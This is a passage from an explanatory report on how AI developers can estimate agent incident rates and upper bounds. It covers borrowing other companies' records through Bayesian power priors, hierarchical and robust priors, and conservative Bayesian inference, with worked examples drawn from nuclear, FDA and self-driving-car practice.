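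A reference model can also lose its status, for example when a serious incident shows that its risks weren't acceptable. A developer relying on it then has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped. A developer that has borrowed an incident rate should do the same without waiting for a regulator. If the competitor revises its count from 6 incidents to 12, and the new incidents have the same mix of causes and uses, the invented developer's adjusted rate doubles to 1 in 10,000. Its best estimate from the borrowed record is then at the limit.

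## Combining the borrowed rate with the developer's own data

The hypothetical developer now has 20,000 runs of its own without an incident and a rate of 1 in 20,000 adapted from a competitor's record. Bayesian updating is the standard way to combine the two, and here it means adding the two incident counts together and the two run counts together. The difficulty is deciding how many of the competitor's runs to include.

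### Updating a rate step by step

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes how plausible each incident rate is before the developer looks at its own record. The developer multiplies the prior at each rate by the probability of seeing its record if that rate were the true one, then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. The resulting distribution, called the posterior, describes how plausible each rate is given both the prior and the record.

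For rare events, the usual prior is a gamma distribution. It has a shape α and a second parameter β, which statisticians confusingly call the rate, but which here is a number of runs. Its density at an incident rate λ is proportional to

λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ)

Under the Poisson model, the probability of x incidents in n runs is proportional to λ^x × e^(−λn). Multiplying the two expressions adds their exponents, so the posterior is another gamma distribution:

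gamma(α, β) becomes gamma(α + x, β + n)

The prior works like an earlier record of α incidents in β runs. If the developer then observes x incidents in n runs, the posterior mean, (α + x)/(β + n), can serve as the best estimate. The 95% upper bound is the 95th percentile of the posterior, which a spreadsheet can calculate.

The developer must first turn its borrowed rate into a prior. The adjusted rate was 5 in 100,000 runs, uncertain by a factor of about 3.5 in either direction. A gamma distribution with α = 3 and β = 53,500 has its median at that rate and about the same spread, so the competitor's record, after the adjustments, counts as about 3 incidents in 53,500 runs. Adding the developer's own 0 incidents in 20,000 runs gives gamma(3, 73,500). The best estimate is now 4.1 in 100,000, or about 1 in 24,500, and the upper bound is 8.6 in 100,000. That bound is below the developer's limit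 of 10 in 100,000 (1 in 10,000).

That result assumes the developer noticed every incident. If its monitors catch only 80% of them, it should add 16,000 runs instead of 20,000, and the bound rises to 9.1.

### The starting prior

Real counts make it easier to compare the methods. In its first search, Anthropic found 3 incidents in 141,006 security test runs, or 2.1 per 100,000. The invented developer rejected these tests as a match for its own agent, but we will assume for now that it accepted them.

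A Bayesian estimate needs a starting prior, set before anyone's data are included. A common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which for incident rates is a gamma distribution with shape 0.5 and rate 0. With the developer's own record alone, the posterior is gamma(0.5, 20,000), and the upper bound is 9.6 in 100,000.

The rule of three gave a bound of 15 from the same clean record. The gap comes entirely from the prior, because a shape of 0.5 puts more weight on rates close to zero. A flat prior, with shape 1, would reproduce the 15. Whether the developer meets its limit therefore depends on which of two supposedly neutral priors it uses. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the US drug regulator, notes that statisticians have no universally preferred prior of this kind, and that the choice can matter a great deal when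 the data contain little information. A developer with no incidents is in that position, so it should fix its starting prior in advance and report the result with the other one too.

### Counting borrowed runs at a discount

The simplest way to limit borrowing is to count each borrowed run as a fraction of a run. Statisticians call this the power prior, because it raises the probability of the borrowed data to a power a between 0 and 1. This power is the discount weight. For x₀ borrowed incidents in n₀ runs, the posterior is

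gamma(α + a·x₀ + x, β + a·n₀ + n)

*From priors to performance* (2026) explains that a weight of 0 leaves only the starting prior, while at a weight of 1 the borrowed data count as much as the developer's own. At a weight of 0.1, the 3 incidents in 141,006 runs count as 0.3 incidents in 14,101 runs.

In the table, rates are per 100,000 runs, and the developer "passes" if its upper bound is below 10.

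| Discount weight | Best estimate | 95% upper bound | Most incidents of its own with which it would pass | Chance of passing if its true rate is twice the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 9.6 | 0 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 7.6 | 0 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2 | 24% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 6 | 89% |

Borrowing hardly changes the best estimate but cuts the upper bound by more than half, so the developer mainly gains certainty, which is unwarranted if the borrowed record doesn't apply to its agent. With the borrowed data at full weight, the developer could have had six incidents in its own 20,000 runs, a rate three times its limit, and still passed. If its true rate were twice the limit, it would pass 89% of the time.

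To check whether a weight is too high, the developer can calculate the bound from the starting prior and the borrowed record, without its own runs. At full weight, the bound is 5.0 in 100,000, so the developer would have met its limit before running its agent once. At a weight of 0.1, the bound is 18 in 100,000, and the developer needs its own data to meet the limit. The FDA describes the same problem in trials on children. If a company borrows adult results without a discount, they may already satisfy the criterion for success, regardless of the results in children.

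The rate of false passes, in the last column of the table, matters because a safety margin exists for cases in which an assumption fails. The FDA advises against using this rate to measure how much an analysis borrows. A developer that borrows has assumed that the other record is relevant, so it is inconsistent to judge the method only in cases where that assumption fails. This is a fair point about measuring borrowing, but the FDA also wants companies to simulate conflicts between the borrowed and the new data.

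Suppose the developer instead borrows the competitor's higher published rate, 6 incidents in 100,000 runs, unadjusted and at full weight. Its best estimate more than doubles, from 2.5 to 5.4, while its bound barely moves, from 9.6 to 9.3. If the competitor's record turns out to be irrelevant, the developer has been too pessimistic and may have delayed a release for nothing. But a developer that borrows a low rate that turns out to be irrelevant has released a system because of someone else's good record. *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting* (2023) likewise found that when a trial borrows results, its error rates depend on how much weight those results get and whether they favour the drug. A developer therefore needs a stronger justification for borrowing a low rate than a high one.

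The choice of what to count also matters more when the weight is high. At full weight, counting Anthropic's six affected runs instead of its three incidents raises the bound from 4.4 to 6.9.

### Choosing the weight

Ibrahim and Chen introduced the power prior in 2000 and intended its weight to express how much the two sets of data differ. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) says that how to set the weight has been an open question ever since. It proposes balancing the harm from a mismatched record against the gain in precision, which gives perfectly compatible data a weight of 1.

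An alternative is to give the weight a prior of its own and estimate it from the data along with the incident rate. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, proved that for a common family of models, as the data grow, the estimated weight goes to zero if the two records differ at all, but doesn't go to one even if they agree completely. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) also found that complete discounting is possible and complete pooling is not, which is better for a safety estimate than the reverse.

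But these results apply when data is plentiful, and the hypothetical developer has very little. The probability of its clean record is 63% if it gives the borrowed record full weight and 49% if it uses a weight of 0.1. These probabilities are too close to determine which weight is better. Any weight the developer estimates from its clean record will mostly reflect its prior on the weight, so it has to justify its choice with arguments about how similar the two systems are.

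### Modelling how developers differ

A hierarchical model replaces the discount weight with an assumption that is easier to discuss. Each developer has its own incident rate, and all these rates come from one common distribution. A simple version is

ln λⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

Here λⱼ is the rate of developer j, μ is the average on the logarithmic scale, and τ is the spread between developers. If τ is zero, all developers have the same rate and the analyst can pool their records, but if τ is large, the other developers' rates are of little use for predicting a new developer's rate. The analyst can fit the model to the existing records, predict the new developer's rate, and use that prediction as a prior, which statisticians call a meta-analytic predictive prior.

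The hierarchical model assumes that the developers' rates are exchangeable. The FDA explains exchangeability with a thought experiment in which someone sees the values without their labels and must not be able to use the values to guess which label belongs to which. For incident rates, a reviewer who saw several developers' rates without names should have no reason to match a particular rate to a particular company. This assumption fails if only one company tested with its safeguards off, because everyone would guess that the highest rate belonged to that company. Analysts have to adjust for the known differences first and treat only the remaining differences as exchangeable, so the five corrections in the previous section have to come before the hierarchical model.

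A given spread between developers implies a particular discount weight. *ANPP* (2024) credits Chen and Ibrahim with working out the relationship in 2006. For a single borrowed record with x₀ incidents, and errors that roughly follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, it is

a ≈ 1 / (1 + 2τ²x₀)

With 3 borrowed incidents, a weight of 0.1 corresponds to a τ of about 1.2, meaning 95% of developers have rates within a factor of 11 of the typical rate. With a weight of 0.5, that factor falls to about 2.2. An engineer who knows several companies' products can say whether their incident rates might differ from the typical rate by a factor of 11, whereas few people have an opinion about whether 0.1 is a good discount weight.

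The formula also shows why different records need different weights. Suppose the borrowed record had 300 incidents in 14.1 million runs. A weight of 0.1 would count it as 30 incidents in 1.41 million runs, which would far outweigh the developer's own 20,000 runs. If developers differ as much as before, the right weight for the longer record is about 0.001, which counts the 300 incidents as about a third of one incident. Even a record long enough to measure a competitor's rate well provides only limited evidence about other developers' rates. A developer with access to several records can give each its own weight. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes a method that estimates these weights together.

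### The actuaries' version

Insurers have combined individual and group records for about a century, because a customer with no claims this year is still likely to have one eventually. Their formula is a weighted average:

estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × borrowed rate, with Z = n / (n + k)

Z is the credibility of the customer's own record, n is its exposure, and k is a constant in the same unit. In the version the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann developed in the 1960s, k for a Poisson rate is the average rate divided by the variance of the rates across customers. The gamma-Poisson model gives the same answer, with k equal to the prior's β. For the competitor's adjusted record, k is 53,500, so the invented developer's 20,000 runs have a credibility of 27%.

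Suppose comparable developers average 5 incidents in 100,000 runs, and their rates have a standard deviation of 5 in 100,000. Then k is 20,000, Z is 50%, and the estimate for a developer with no incidents is 2.5 in 100,000. If the standard deviation is half as large, k is 80,000, Z is 20%, and the estimate is 4 in 100,000. The formula is easy to explain to a board or a regulator, but it produces only a best estimate, so the developer still needs the posterior for an upper bound.

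This example also shows how a developer could choose assumptions that favor it. A developer with no recorded incidents gets a lower best estimate by arguing that developers differ widely, because its own data then counts for more. When it borrows a low rate, it gets a lower upper bound by arguing that developers are similar. It should make one assumption about how much developers differ and use it for both figures.

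### Letting borrowing fade under conflict

A fixed discount weight stays the same even if the developer's own data later contradict the borrowed rate. A robust prior avoids this by mixing two priors, one built from the borrowed record and one that is deliberately vague. *hdbayes* (2025) writes it as

prior(λ) = γ × informative(λ) + (1 − γ) × vague(λ)

*Including historical control data in simultaneous inference for pre-clinical multi-arm studies* (2026) interprets the two parts as competing models. One recommends borrowing, the other recommends ignoring the borrowed data completely, and the weight on the vague part measures the analyst's scepticism. Once the developer's own data arrive, it updates γ to

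γ′ = γm₁ / (γm₁ + (1 − γ)m₀)

Here m₁ is the probability of the developer's actual record under the informative part, and m₀ is its probability under the vague part.

Suppose the developer puts a weight of 80% on the borrowed record of 3 incidents in 141,006 runs and 20% on a vague gamma prior with shape 0.5 and a mean of 10 incidents per 100,000 runs. It then sees four incidents in 20,000 runs of its own. The probability of that outcome was about 0.4% under the borrowed record and about 5% under the vague prior, so the weight on the borrowed record falls from 80% to 22%. The best estimate becomes 15 incidents per 100,000 runs, compared with 4.7 under full pooling.

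With a clean record, however, the robust prior offers hardly any protection against a borrowed rate that is too low. Zero incidents are consistent with a low rate, so the weight on the borrowed rate rises from 80% to 85%, and the upper bound is 4.7 instead of the 4.4 from full pooling. Even if the developer starts with equal weights, the bound rises only to 5.4. The method detects the problem only after the first few incidents, so it does little to justify a low bound before launch.

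The vague part can also be too vague. If the developer spreads it out so that it averages 1 incident in 100 runs, it gives little probability to any particular record, so the borrowed record keeps a weight of 51% even after four incidents. The developer should therefore justify the vague part as carefully as the informative one. Centring it near the acceptable limit is a reasonable default.

### When the record contradicts the borrowed rate

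Suppose the developer instead borrowed the much higher rate of 2.1 in 10,000 derived earlier for sealed security tests. At that rate, it should have seen about 4.2 incidents in its 20,000 runs, and the chance of seeing none would be e^(−4.2), or about 1.5%. Either the developer was very lucky, or the borrowed rate or the incident record is wrong.

Before looking for the cause, the developer should check that the conflict is real. The 1.5% treats the borrowed rate as exact. For a gamma prior, the chance of a clean record is

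(β / (β + n))^α

If the rate of 2.1 in 10,000 is uncertain by a factor of about 12, which is realistic for a figure that includes a guess, then α is about 1, β is about 4,800 and the chance is 19%. That is too high to indicate a meaningful conflict. A developer should set the threshold for a conflict in advance, at 5% for instance, and shouldn't widen the prior afterwards just to get above it.

If the conflict is real, the most flattering explanation is that the developer's agent is safer than the others. The developer should consider that explanation last and check its own records first, because an error there would also make every other calculation in its file too optimistic. If its monitors catch no more than 71% of incidents, the chance of an empty log is at least 5% and the conflict disappears. The developer can measure the detection rate by staging incidents or by manually searching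 a random sample of runs. If detection is poor, it should reduce its exposure figure accordingly and repeat the update.

The runs may also have given the agent too few opportunities to cause damage. If fewer than about 14,300 of the 20,000 runs gave it access to anything it could damage, that alone would explain the clean record. The developer then has to exclude the runs without such access from its exposure, even though this makes the record weaker evidence.

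The borrowed rate may also not fit. That is the most likely explanation here, since the rate comes from security tests, not ordinary customer work. The developer can replace or adjust such a rate, but only for a reason it would also have accepted if the rate had been conveniently low. It should keep the rejected rate on file.

If none of this explains the gap, the agent may really be safer. The developer then needs to name the cause and test it. If an approval step stops most of the dangerous actions, that evidence belongs in the correction for safeguards. A developer that has already made this correction can't use the same approval step again to dismiss a borrowed rate that is still too high.

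Finally, the developer's record may just be luck, and more runs would help test this. Another 10,000 clean runs would reduce the chance of such a record at the borrowed rate from 1.5% to 0.2%. Until the developer finds the cause, it should work out its decision both with and without the borrowed rate and, if the two answers differ, act on the more cautious one.

### How nuclear regulators handle borrowing

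Nuclear engineers have combined borrowed and local failure rates for decades. A single plant rarely has enough failures of one kind to estimate a rate, but the industry as a whole does. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2003 handbook, NUREG/CR-6823, explains how to build a prior from industry-wide data, update it with a plant's own record and check whether the prior and the record are consistent.

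Training material from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) works through an example of a plant losing its outside power supply. The industry prior is gamma(1.58, 43.96 years), an average of one loss every 28 years. The plant had one loss in 9.2 years, so the posterior is gamma(2.58, 53.16 years), or one loss every 21 years. The plant's own record gets a credibility weight of only 17%, because 9.2 years is a short time for an event this rare, but the single loss still raises the estimated rate by 35%. The record doesn't conflict with the prior, under which a plant has a 26% chance of at least one loss in that period.

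AI developers can use the nuclear industry's equations today, but they lack most of the conditions this method relies on. Nuclear plants use similar pumps, valves and generators, and analysts can count the hours each one has run. American regulators have failure data going back to the 1990s. AI developers change their products every few months and mostly publish incidents without exposure data. Their priors will be much weaker until the AI industry shares its counts.

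### What the FDA asks of companies that borrow

The FDA's draft guidance, published in January 2026, isn't binding and covers trials of drugs and biological products, but it is the most detailed official account of how to justify borrowed data. One of its examples is Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, which the FDA approved in 2022 after an analysis that combined a late-stage trial with an earlier, smaller one.

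Companies should specify the prior and the method for choosing the sources before the trial. They should evaluate all the relevant evidence, including any that gives reason for scepticism, and explain how they avoided picking the most favourable studies, which for an AI developer would be the records with the fewest incidents. They should also describe each source they excluded and explain why. The FDA adds that it can help to decide how to borrow without knowing the results of the trials in question.

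The guidance doesn't set a maximum discount weight. Instead, companies should report how much the prior contributes, for instance as an effective sample size (the number of new patients that would provide as much information), which they can compare with the size of the trial. For the invented developer, the 141,006 borrowed runs would be 88% of the total at full weight and 41% even at a weight of 0.1. A reader who sees only "discount weight 0.1" might think the borrowed record hardly matters, so the developer should report both the weight and the borrowed runs' share of the total.

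The FDA also expects the final report to show the results under other reasonable priors and with more and less borrowing. In *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, the statistician Ji (2026) interprets the draft as allowing companies to use Bayesian methods but requiring them to justify their criteria and priors and test the design beforehand.

An AI developer is in a worse position than a drug company in one respect. A drug company that borrows outside data to make a trial smaller still runs the trial, often with a control group, and the FDA reviews the plan before the data come in. An AI developer may have no trial beyond its first few thousand runs, and in most cases nobody outside the company sees its prior in advance. The developer can partly make up for this by sending a dated plan to an outside reviewer before extracting any incident counts.

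### Can a handful of developers show how much developers differ?

The hierarchical model depends on τ, the spread between developers, which critics rightly object can't be estimated reliably from a few companies. If an analyst knew the exact incident rates of three developers and calculated their standard deviation on the logarithmic scale, the true value could be anywhere from half to six times that figure. With ten developers, the range would still be 0.7 to 1.8 times. The uncertainty is greater in practice because the rates aren't known exactly, companies count incidents differently, and the records from the summer's cyber tests aren't all independent.

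Drug researchers have the same difficulty, because a new trial often has only a few predecessors. They put a prior on τ and disclose it. In an example from *bayprior* (2026), a software package for building and documenting priors, an analyst with three earlier trials gives τ a half-normal prior with scale 1. The resulting prior for the response rate in the next trial runs from 18% to 45%. The package also reports the updated distribution of τ, so a reviewer can see how much variation the analysis assumed.

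This makes the assumption explicit but no better supported, and with three records the posterior for τ will look much like its prior. Other evidence can help narrow τ down. In the simulated recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, two models from the same company differed by a factor of about 2.7. If that gap is typical, τ is around 0.7 between models of one developer and probably larger between companies. One pair of models in one scenario is weak evidence, but it is enough to rule out treating other developers' runs as one's own.

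The more convincing reply is that a developer doesn't need to know τ if its decision is the same across all plausible values. Under the half-normal assumption, most developers are within a factor of 4 of the typical rate if τ is at its median, and within a factor of 47 if it is at its 95th percentile. The borrowed data (3 incidents in 141,006 runs) get discount weights of 0.27 and 0.04 respectively. With the Jeffreys prior, the upper bounds are 6.2 and 8.6 in 100,000, both below the limit of 10. With the flat prior, they are 7.7 and 12.5, and the second exceeds the limit.

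With the flat prior, the objection holds because the decision depends on a spread that nobody can yet measure. The developer can resolve this by collecting more of its own data. About 6,500 further clean runs would bring the 12.5 below the limit, compared with the 10,000 it would need without borrowing. If it assumes that developers differ that widely, borrowing another company's 141,006 runs replaces about 3,500 of its own.

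## Making a claim from partial prior knowledge

An ordinary Bayesian update needs a complete prior distribution. Few developers can defend one, and when there are no incidents its shape can determine the result, as it did with the Jeffreys and flat priors. Conservative Bayesian inference, which researchers have developed since 2011 for safety-critical software such as nuclear shutdown systems, lets the developer state only what it can defend, for example that it is 90% confident its rate is at most 1 in 100,000. From the many priors consistent with that statement, the analyst finds the one least favourable to the developer's claim, updates it with the developer's record and reports the result. Every other prior that fits the statement would give at least as much confidence in the claim.

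### The basic theorem

Suppose that before its first run, the developer has confidence t that its incident rate is at most e. (In this section e is a rate, not the base of natural logarithms.) It wants to claim that the rate is at most its acceptable limit p, which is higher than e. It then completes n runs without an incident, which has probability (1 − x)^n if the true rate is x.

Imagine an opponent who has to respect the developer's statement but wants the claim to look as weak as possible. The opponent must place a probability of t somewhere between zero and e. Clean runs favour low rates, so the opponent places all of it at e, where the clean record helps least. The remaining 1 − t has to go above e. Any of it between e and p would still count in favour of the claim, so the opponent places it all just above p. There the claim is false, but a clean record is as likely as it can be when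 the claim is false. Bayes' rule then gives the least confidence the developer can have in its claim:

confidence = t(1 − e)^n / [t(1 − e)^n + (1 − t)(1 − p)^n]

For the invented developer, let e be 1 in 100,000, p be 1 in 10,000 and n be 20,000. Then (1 − e)^n is 0.819 and (1 − p)^n is 0.135. If t is 0.9, the confidence is 0.737 / (0.737 + 0.0135), or about 98%.

| Prior confidence t | Confidence after 20,000 clean runs | Clean runs needed for 95% |
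|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 57,100 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 32,700 |
| 0.76 | 95% | 20,000 |
| 0.9 | 98% | 8,300 |

The rule of three required 30,000 clean runs whatever the developer believed beforehand. The conservative method requires fewer runs if the developer has good prior evidence and more if it doesn't. At t = 0.9, the developer was already 90% confident before the first run, and the 20,000 runs only raised that to 98%. A reviewer should therefore spend more time checking the evidence for t than checking the arithmetic.

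The number of clean runs needed also depends on e. If the developer can defend only an e of 1 in 20,000 at 90% confidence, it needs 14,900 clean runs instead of 8,300. No number of clean runs can support a limit stricter than e, because the developer's statement allows the opponent to put all of t at e.

### Where the prior confidence comes from

The best source for t is a safety mechanism simple enough to verify with conventional methods. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car with a separate system that brings it to a safe stop. Engineers can verify that system even though they can't verify the machine-learning software that drives the car. The equivalent for an AI agent might be a fixed rule, outside the model, that blocks any deletion until a backup exists.

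An assessor can estimate t from the share of earlier systems that passed the same checks and later proved as safe as expected, then lower the figure somewhat in case the history is unreliable. Suppose nine of ten earlier agents with the same kind of rule turned out to have incident rates below 1 in 100,000. That suggests t = 0.9, but a sample of ten is also compatible with a true share of only 61%. At t = 0.61, the developer's confidence in its claim falls to 90%. Few companies will have such a history, because showing that just one earlier agent had a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without an incident.

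A borrowed record can also supply t, but it may not support a rate as low as the developer would like. After adjustment, the competitor's record counted as 3 incidents in 53,500 runs. Under the gamma distribution with those values, the probability that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 is under 2%, and the probability that it is below 1 in 20,000 is 50%. With e = 1 in 20,000 and t = 0.5, the developer's confidence after its 20,000 clean runs is only 73%.

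The full gamma prior gave 98% from the same data, so 25 percentage points of that confidence came from the shape of the curve. The developer can recover most of this difference by defending one more point on the curve. The competitor's record also implies a 90% prior probability that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the developer adds this statement, the opponent can put only 10% of the prior probability above the limit, and the worst-case confidence rises to 94.6%. A reviewer can question two such statements much more easily than a full curve.

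### What one incident does

A single incident reduces the confidence in this claim to zero, however many clean runs surround it. The developer said only that the agent's rate was probably at most e, so the opponent can put all of t on a rate of exactly zero. An agent with that rate never has an incident, so the first incident rules it out and leaves only the probability above the limit.

To prevent this, the developer also has to state a lower limit, a rate that its system certainly can't go below. Zhao and colleagues used one death in 10^15 miles for self-driving cars, because a tyre or engine can fail on a motorway even if the software is perfect. An AI developer could similarly base its limit on the rate at which hardware faults or ambiguous instructions would cause incidents with any model.

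Suppose the invented developer has t = 0.9, sets a lower limit of 1 in 10 million on its incident rate, and then has one incident in its 20,000 runs. Its confidence that it meets its acceptable limit drops from 98% to 6%, and it would need about 77,000 runs in total, with no further incident, to reach 95%. With a lower limit of 1 in a million, it would need only 54,000. The developer therefore has an odd incentive to claim that its system can't be very good. A reviewer should check that the incident rate really can't be below the lower limit and that the developer set that limit before the incident.

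### The self-driving-car figures

Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues compared their own method with this figure, using the example of a company aiming for cars a hundred times safer than human drivers. The company would need only 69 million miles if it were 90% confident beforehand that it had met its goal, but 476 million if it were 10% confident.

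Once deaths have occurred, the company with 90% prior confidence needs many more miles than a Bayesian analysis with a flat prior requires. To claim a death rate about 62% below the human one after one death, it would need 3.9 billion miles instead of 1.15 billion. To claim a rate 20% below the human one after 43 deaths, it would need 79 billion miles instead of 6.4 billion. Zhao and colleagues argue that the larger figures serve public safety because a flat prior contains unjustified optimistic assumptions.

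Much of the extra distance, however, comes from the very low floor of one death in 10^15 miles. If the company could defend a floor of one in 10^12, the 3.9 billion miles would fall to 2.2 billion. The floor also matters for Waymo, whose cars had driven 271 million miles by mid-2026. That would be almost four times the 69 million if there were no deaths, but with one death the same assumptions require about 1.6 billion miles to support the claim that the cars are as safe as human drivers.

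Redesigns also bias the record, because they can make earlier failure data obsolete. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018) applied the method to underwater robots. They noted that when this happens, only runs without failures are left, and ordinary Bayesian estimates from those runs are very optimistic.

### Predicting the next runs

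A developer deciding on a release may care less about the long-run incident rate than about whether the next 10,000 runs will pass without an incident. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, November 2025) derives the worst case for this prediction. Earlier work had solved special cases, but this paper's formula allows any number of past failures and prior statements. The assessor divides the possible failure rates into intervals and gives a probability for each.

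After a failure, the assessor needs at least three intervals. With only two, the opponent can put the lower interval's probability on a rate of zero, which the failure rules out, and the upper interval's on a rate close to 100%. The predicted chance of completing the next runs without failure is then zero. A middle interval that begins above zero and ends well below 100% prevents this. Salako and Muhammad argue that a prediction of zero shows which unfavourable possibilities the assessor's evidence has not excluded, even if it would seem absurd to many people for software that has nearly always worked.

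The upper end of the middle interval also limits what the developer can claim. If it is 1 in 100,000, then after any incident the developer can claim at most a 90% chance of completing the next 10,000 runs without another, or 37% for the next 100,000. More incident-free runs can raise the claim toward these limits but not past them.

Salako and Muhammad also compared their method with a flat prior. An assessor with a flat prior needs 4,602 past tasks without a failure to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 tasks. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rate: below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The requirement rose to 46,861 tasks. If there was one failure among the past tasks, the assessor needed 9,229 tasks with the full flat prior and 52,320 with only the three probabilities. The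 flat prior gives almost all the probability to high failure rates, so these figures apply to an assessor who starts with very little confidence in the program.

After a developer fixes the fault behind an incident, it is more conservative to keep both the failure and the earlier successes in the record, and to assume that the fix changed nothing, than to discard the record and start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad cite Littlewood and Wright (1997) for this result.

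Predictions of this kind suit a staged release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company limits its first deployment to what a worst-case prediction supports, then expands it as incident-free operation improves the prediction. Salako and Muhammad found that when logs record that a safety monitor failed, but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, assessors who try to use them cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. The invented developer should therefore record the type of each incident as well as the total number.

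### Arguing that a new system is no worse

Regulators have long accepted arguments that compare a new system with an old one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples. American rules let a company sell some medical devices by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and French law requires that a change to a railway leave it at least as safe as before. The EU code's category of "similarly safe or safer" models relies on the same idea.

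How much confidence this transfers depends on how sure the developer is of the comparison. Let s be its confidence that the new system's rate is no higher than the old one's. Suppose the old system has m clean runs and the new one has n, and the developer has confidence t that the old system's rate is at most e. Zhao and colleagues proved that the least confidence in the new system is A / (A + B + C), where

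A = (t + s − 1)(1 − e)^(m+n)

B = (1 − t)(1 − p)^(m+n)

C = (1 − s)(1 − l)^m (1 − p)^n

Here l is the lower limit on the rate. The formula applies when t + s > 1, and otherwise the least confidence is zero. A is the case where both systems are good, B is the case where both are just above the limit, and C is the case where the old system was nearly perfect and the new one is just above the limit.

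Suppose the invented developer replaces its model after 20,000 clean runs. Before those runs, it was 90% confident that the old model's rate was at most 1 in 100,000, and it is 95% confident that the new model is no worse. Before the new model runs at all, the developer can be 92% confident that it meets the limit of 1 in 10,000, compared with 98% for the old one. To reach 95%, the new model needs about 6,100 clean runs.

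A longer clean record for the old model can lower the developer's confidence in the new one, which falls to 86% with 100,000 clean runs and to 70% with 200,000. The longer the old model goes without an incident, the more likely it is to have been nearly perfect. The developer's 5% doubt then matters more, because the developer hasn't ruled out that a nearly perfect model could have a much worse successor.

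The car figures show the same sensitivity. Suppose a company has driven the 69 million miles in one city and wants to make the same claim in another. It needs no further miles there if it is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, 19 million if it is 99% sure, and 170 million if it is 80% sure. The last figure is higher than the 69 million for the first city because the company had direct grounds for confidence there but has only the comparison for the second. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, found that direct grounds for confidence in the new system noticeably improve the result.

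*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises companies for either reusing an old record in full or discarding it. Its example is a car that has driven through the winter and now faces summer, when dangerous conditions make up 9% of situations instead of 14%. The paper assumes 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. A thousand clean winter scenarios then count as about 120 summer ones, equivalent to a discount weight of 0.12, and further winter driving adds less and less. The car stays the same, so the figure shouldn't be carried over to a new model.

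### When the comparison fails

The evidence for "no worse" varies in strength. Of the several cases Salako and colleagues describe, the strongest is adding an independent safety monitor to an otherwise unchanged system. Any failure that gets past the monitor would also have happened without it, so the failure rate can't rise, whatever it was before. Adding an approval step to the same agent is nearly as strong a case, provided customers don't respond by giving the agent riskier work.

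A repair is less certain, because fixes sometimes introduce new faults. The developer can estimate s from how often its earlier fixes made things worse. A replacement built with better methods provides even weaker evidence. These methods produce better systems on average, but the new system may be unusually poor, or the old one may have been unusually good. A newly trained AI model is this kind of replacement.

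New abilities weaken the "no worse" argument most because they can bring new kinds of incident. Suppose the new model halves the incident rate on every task the old one did, from 2 to 1 in 100,000 runs, but can also manage cloud servers. If 10% of its runs involve managing servers, and 1 in 500 of those causes an incident, its overall rate is about 2 in 10,000, twice the limit. As with a borrowed rate, the developer needs separate evidence for server management, and it should restrict the "no worse" argument to the old tasks.

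Littlewood and colleagues also calculated the worst-case average failure rate of a new system. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails in at most 1 in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests, the worst-case average for the new system is 11%, since its failure rate has no upper limit if the comparison is wrong. Ten tests without a failure reduce this to 0.5%, and 1,000 reduce it to just over 0.1%, but no amount of testing takes it below 0.1%, the bound on the old system.

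They found that using the distribution for the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one is too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, the old system's average failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. After the new system passes 10,000 tests without a failure, the usual update gives a rate of 0.8 in 10,000, while the worst case is 1.4 in 10,000. The worst case is higher because an improvement may have turned a terrible system into a mediocre one. Failure-free tests would soon have ruled out the terrible system, but a mediocre one can pass many of them.

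### Objections to the method

The worst-case prior looks artificial because it allows an agent only two incident rates, exactly 1 in 100,000 or just over 1 in 10,000, and nobody believes those are the only possibilities. Salako and Muhammad (2025) answer that the prior shows only how badly things could turn out if the developer's statements are true, and that those statements, not the prior, express the developer's beliefs. As the assessor adds more detailed statements, the result approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian analysis. This answer is convincing when a claim passes the worst case, but when a claim fails, the method can't distinguish a dangerous system from one whose developer said too little about it.

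The worst-case prior also depends on the question, so a developer has to find it again for each figure it reports. With t = 0.5, the prior that gives the invented developer the highest average incident rate puts its pessimistic half at about 7 in 100,000. That is below the limit, so reusing this prior to test the claim would give 100% confidence instead of 86%. Zhao and colleagues warn that such mistakes always make the result too optimistic.

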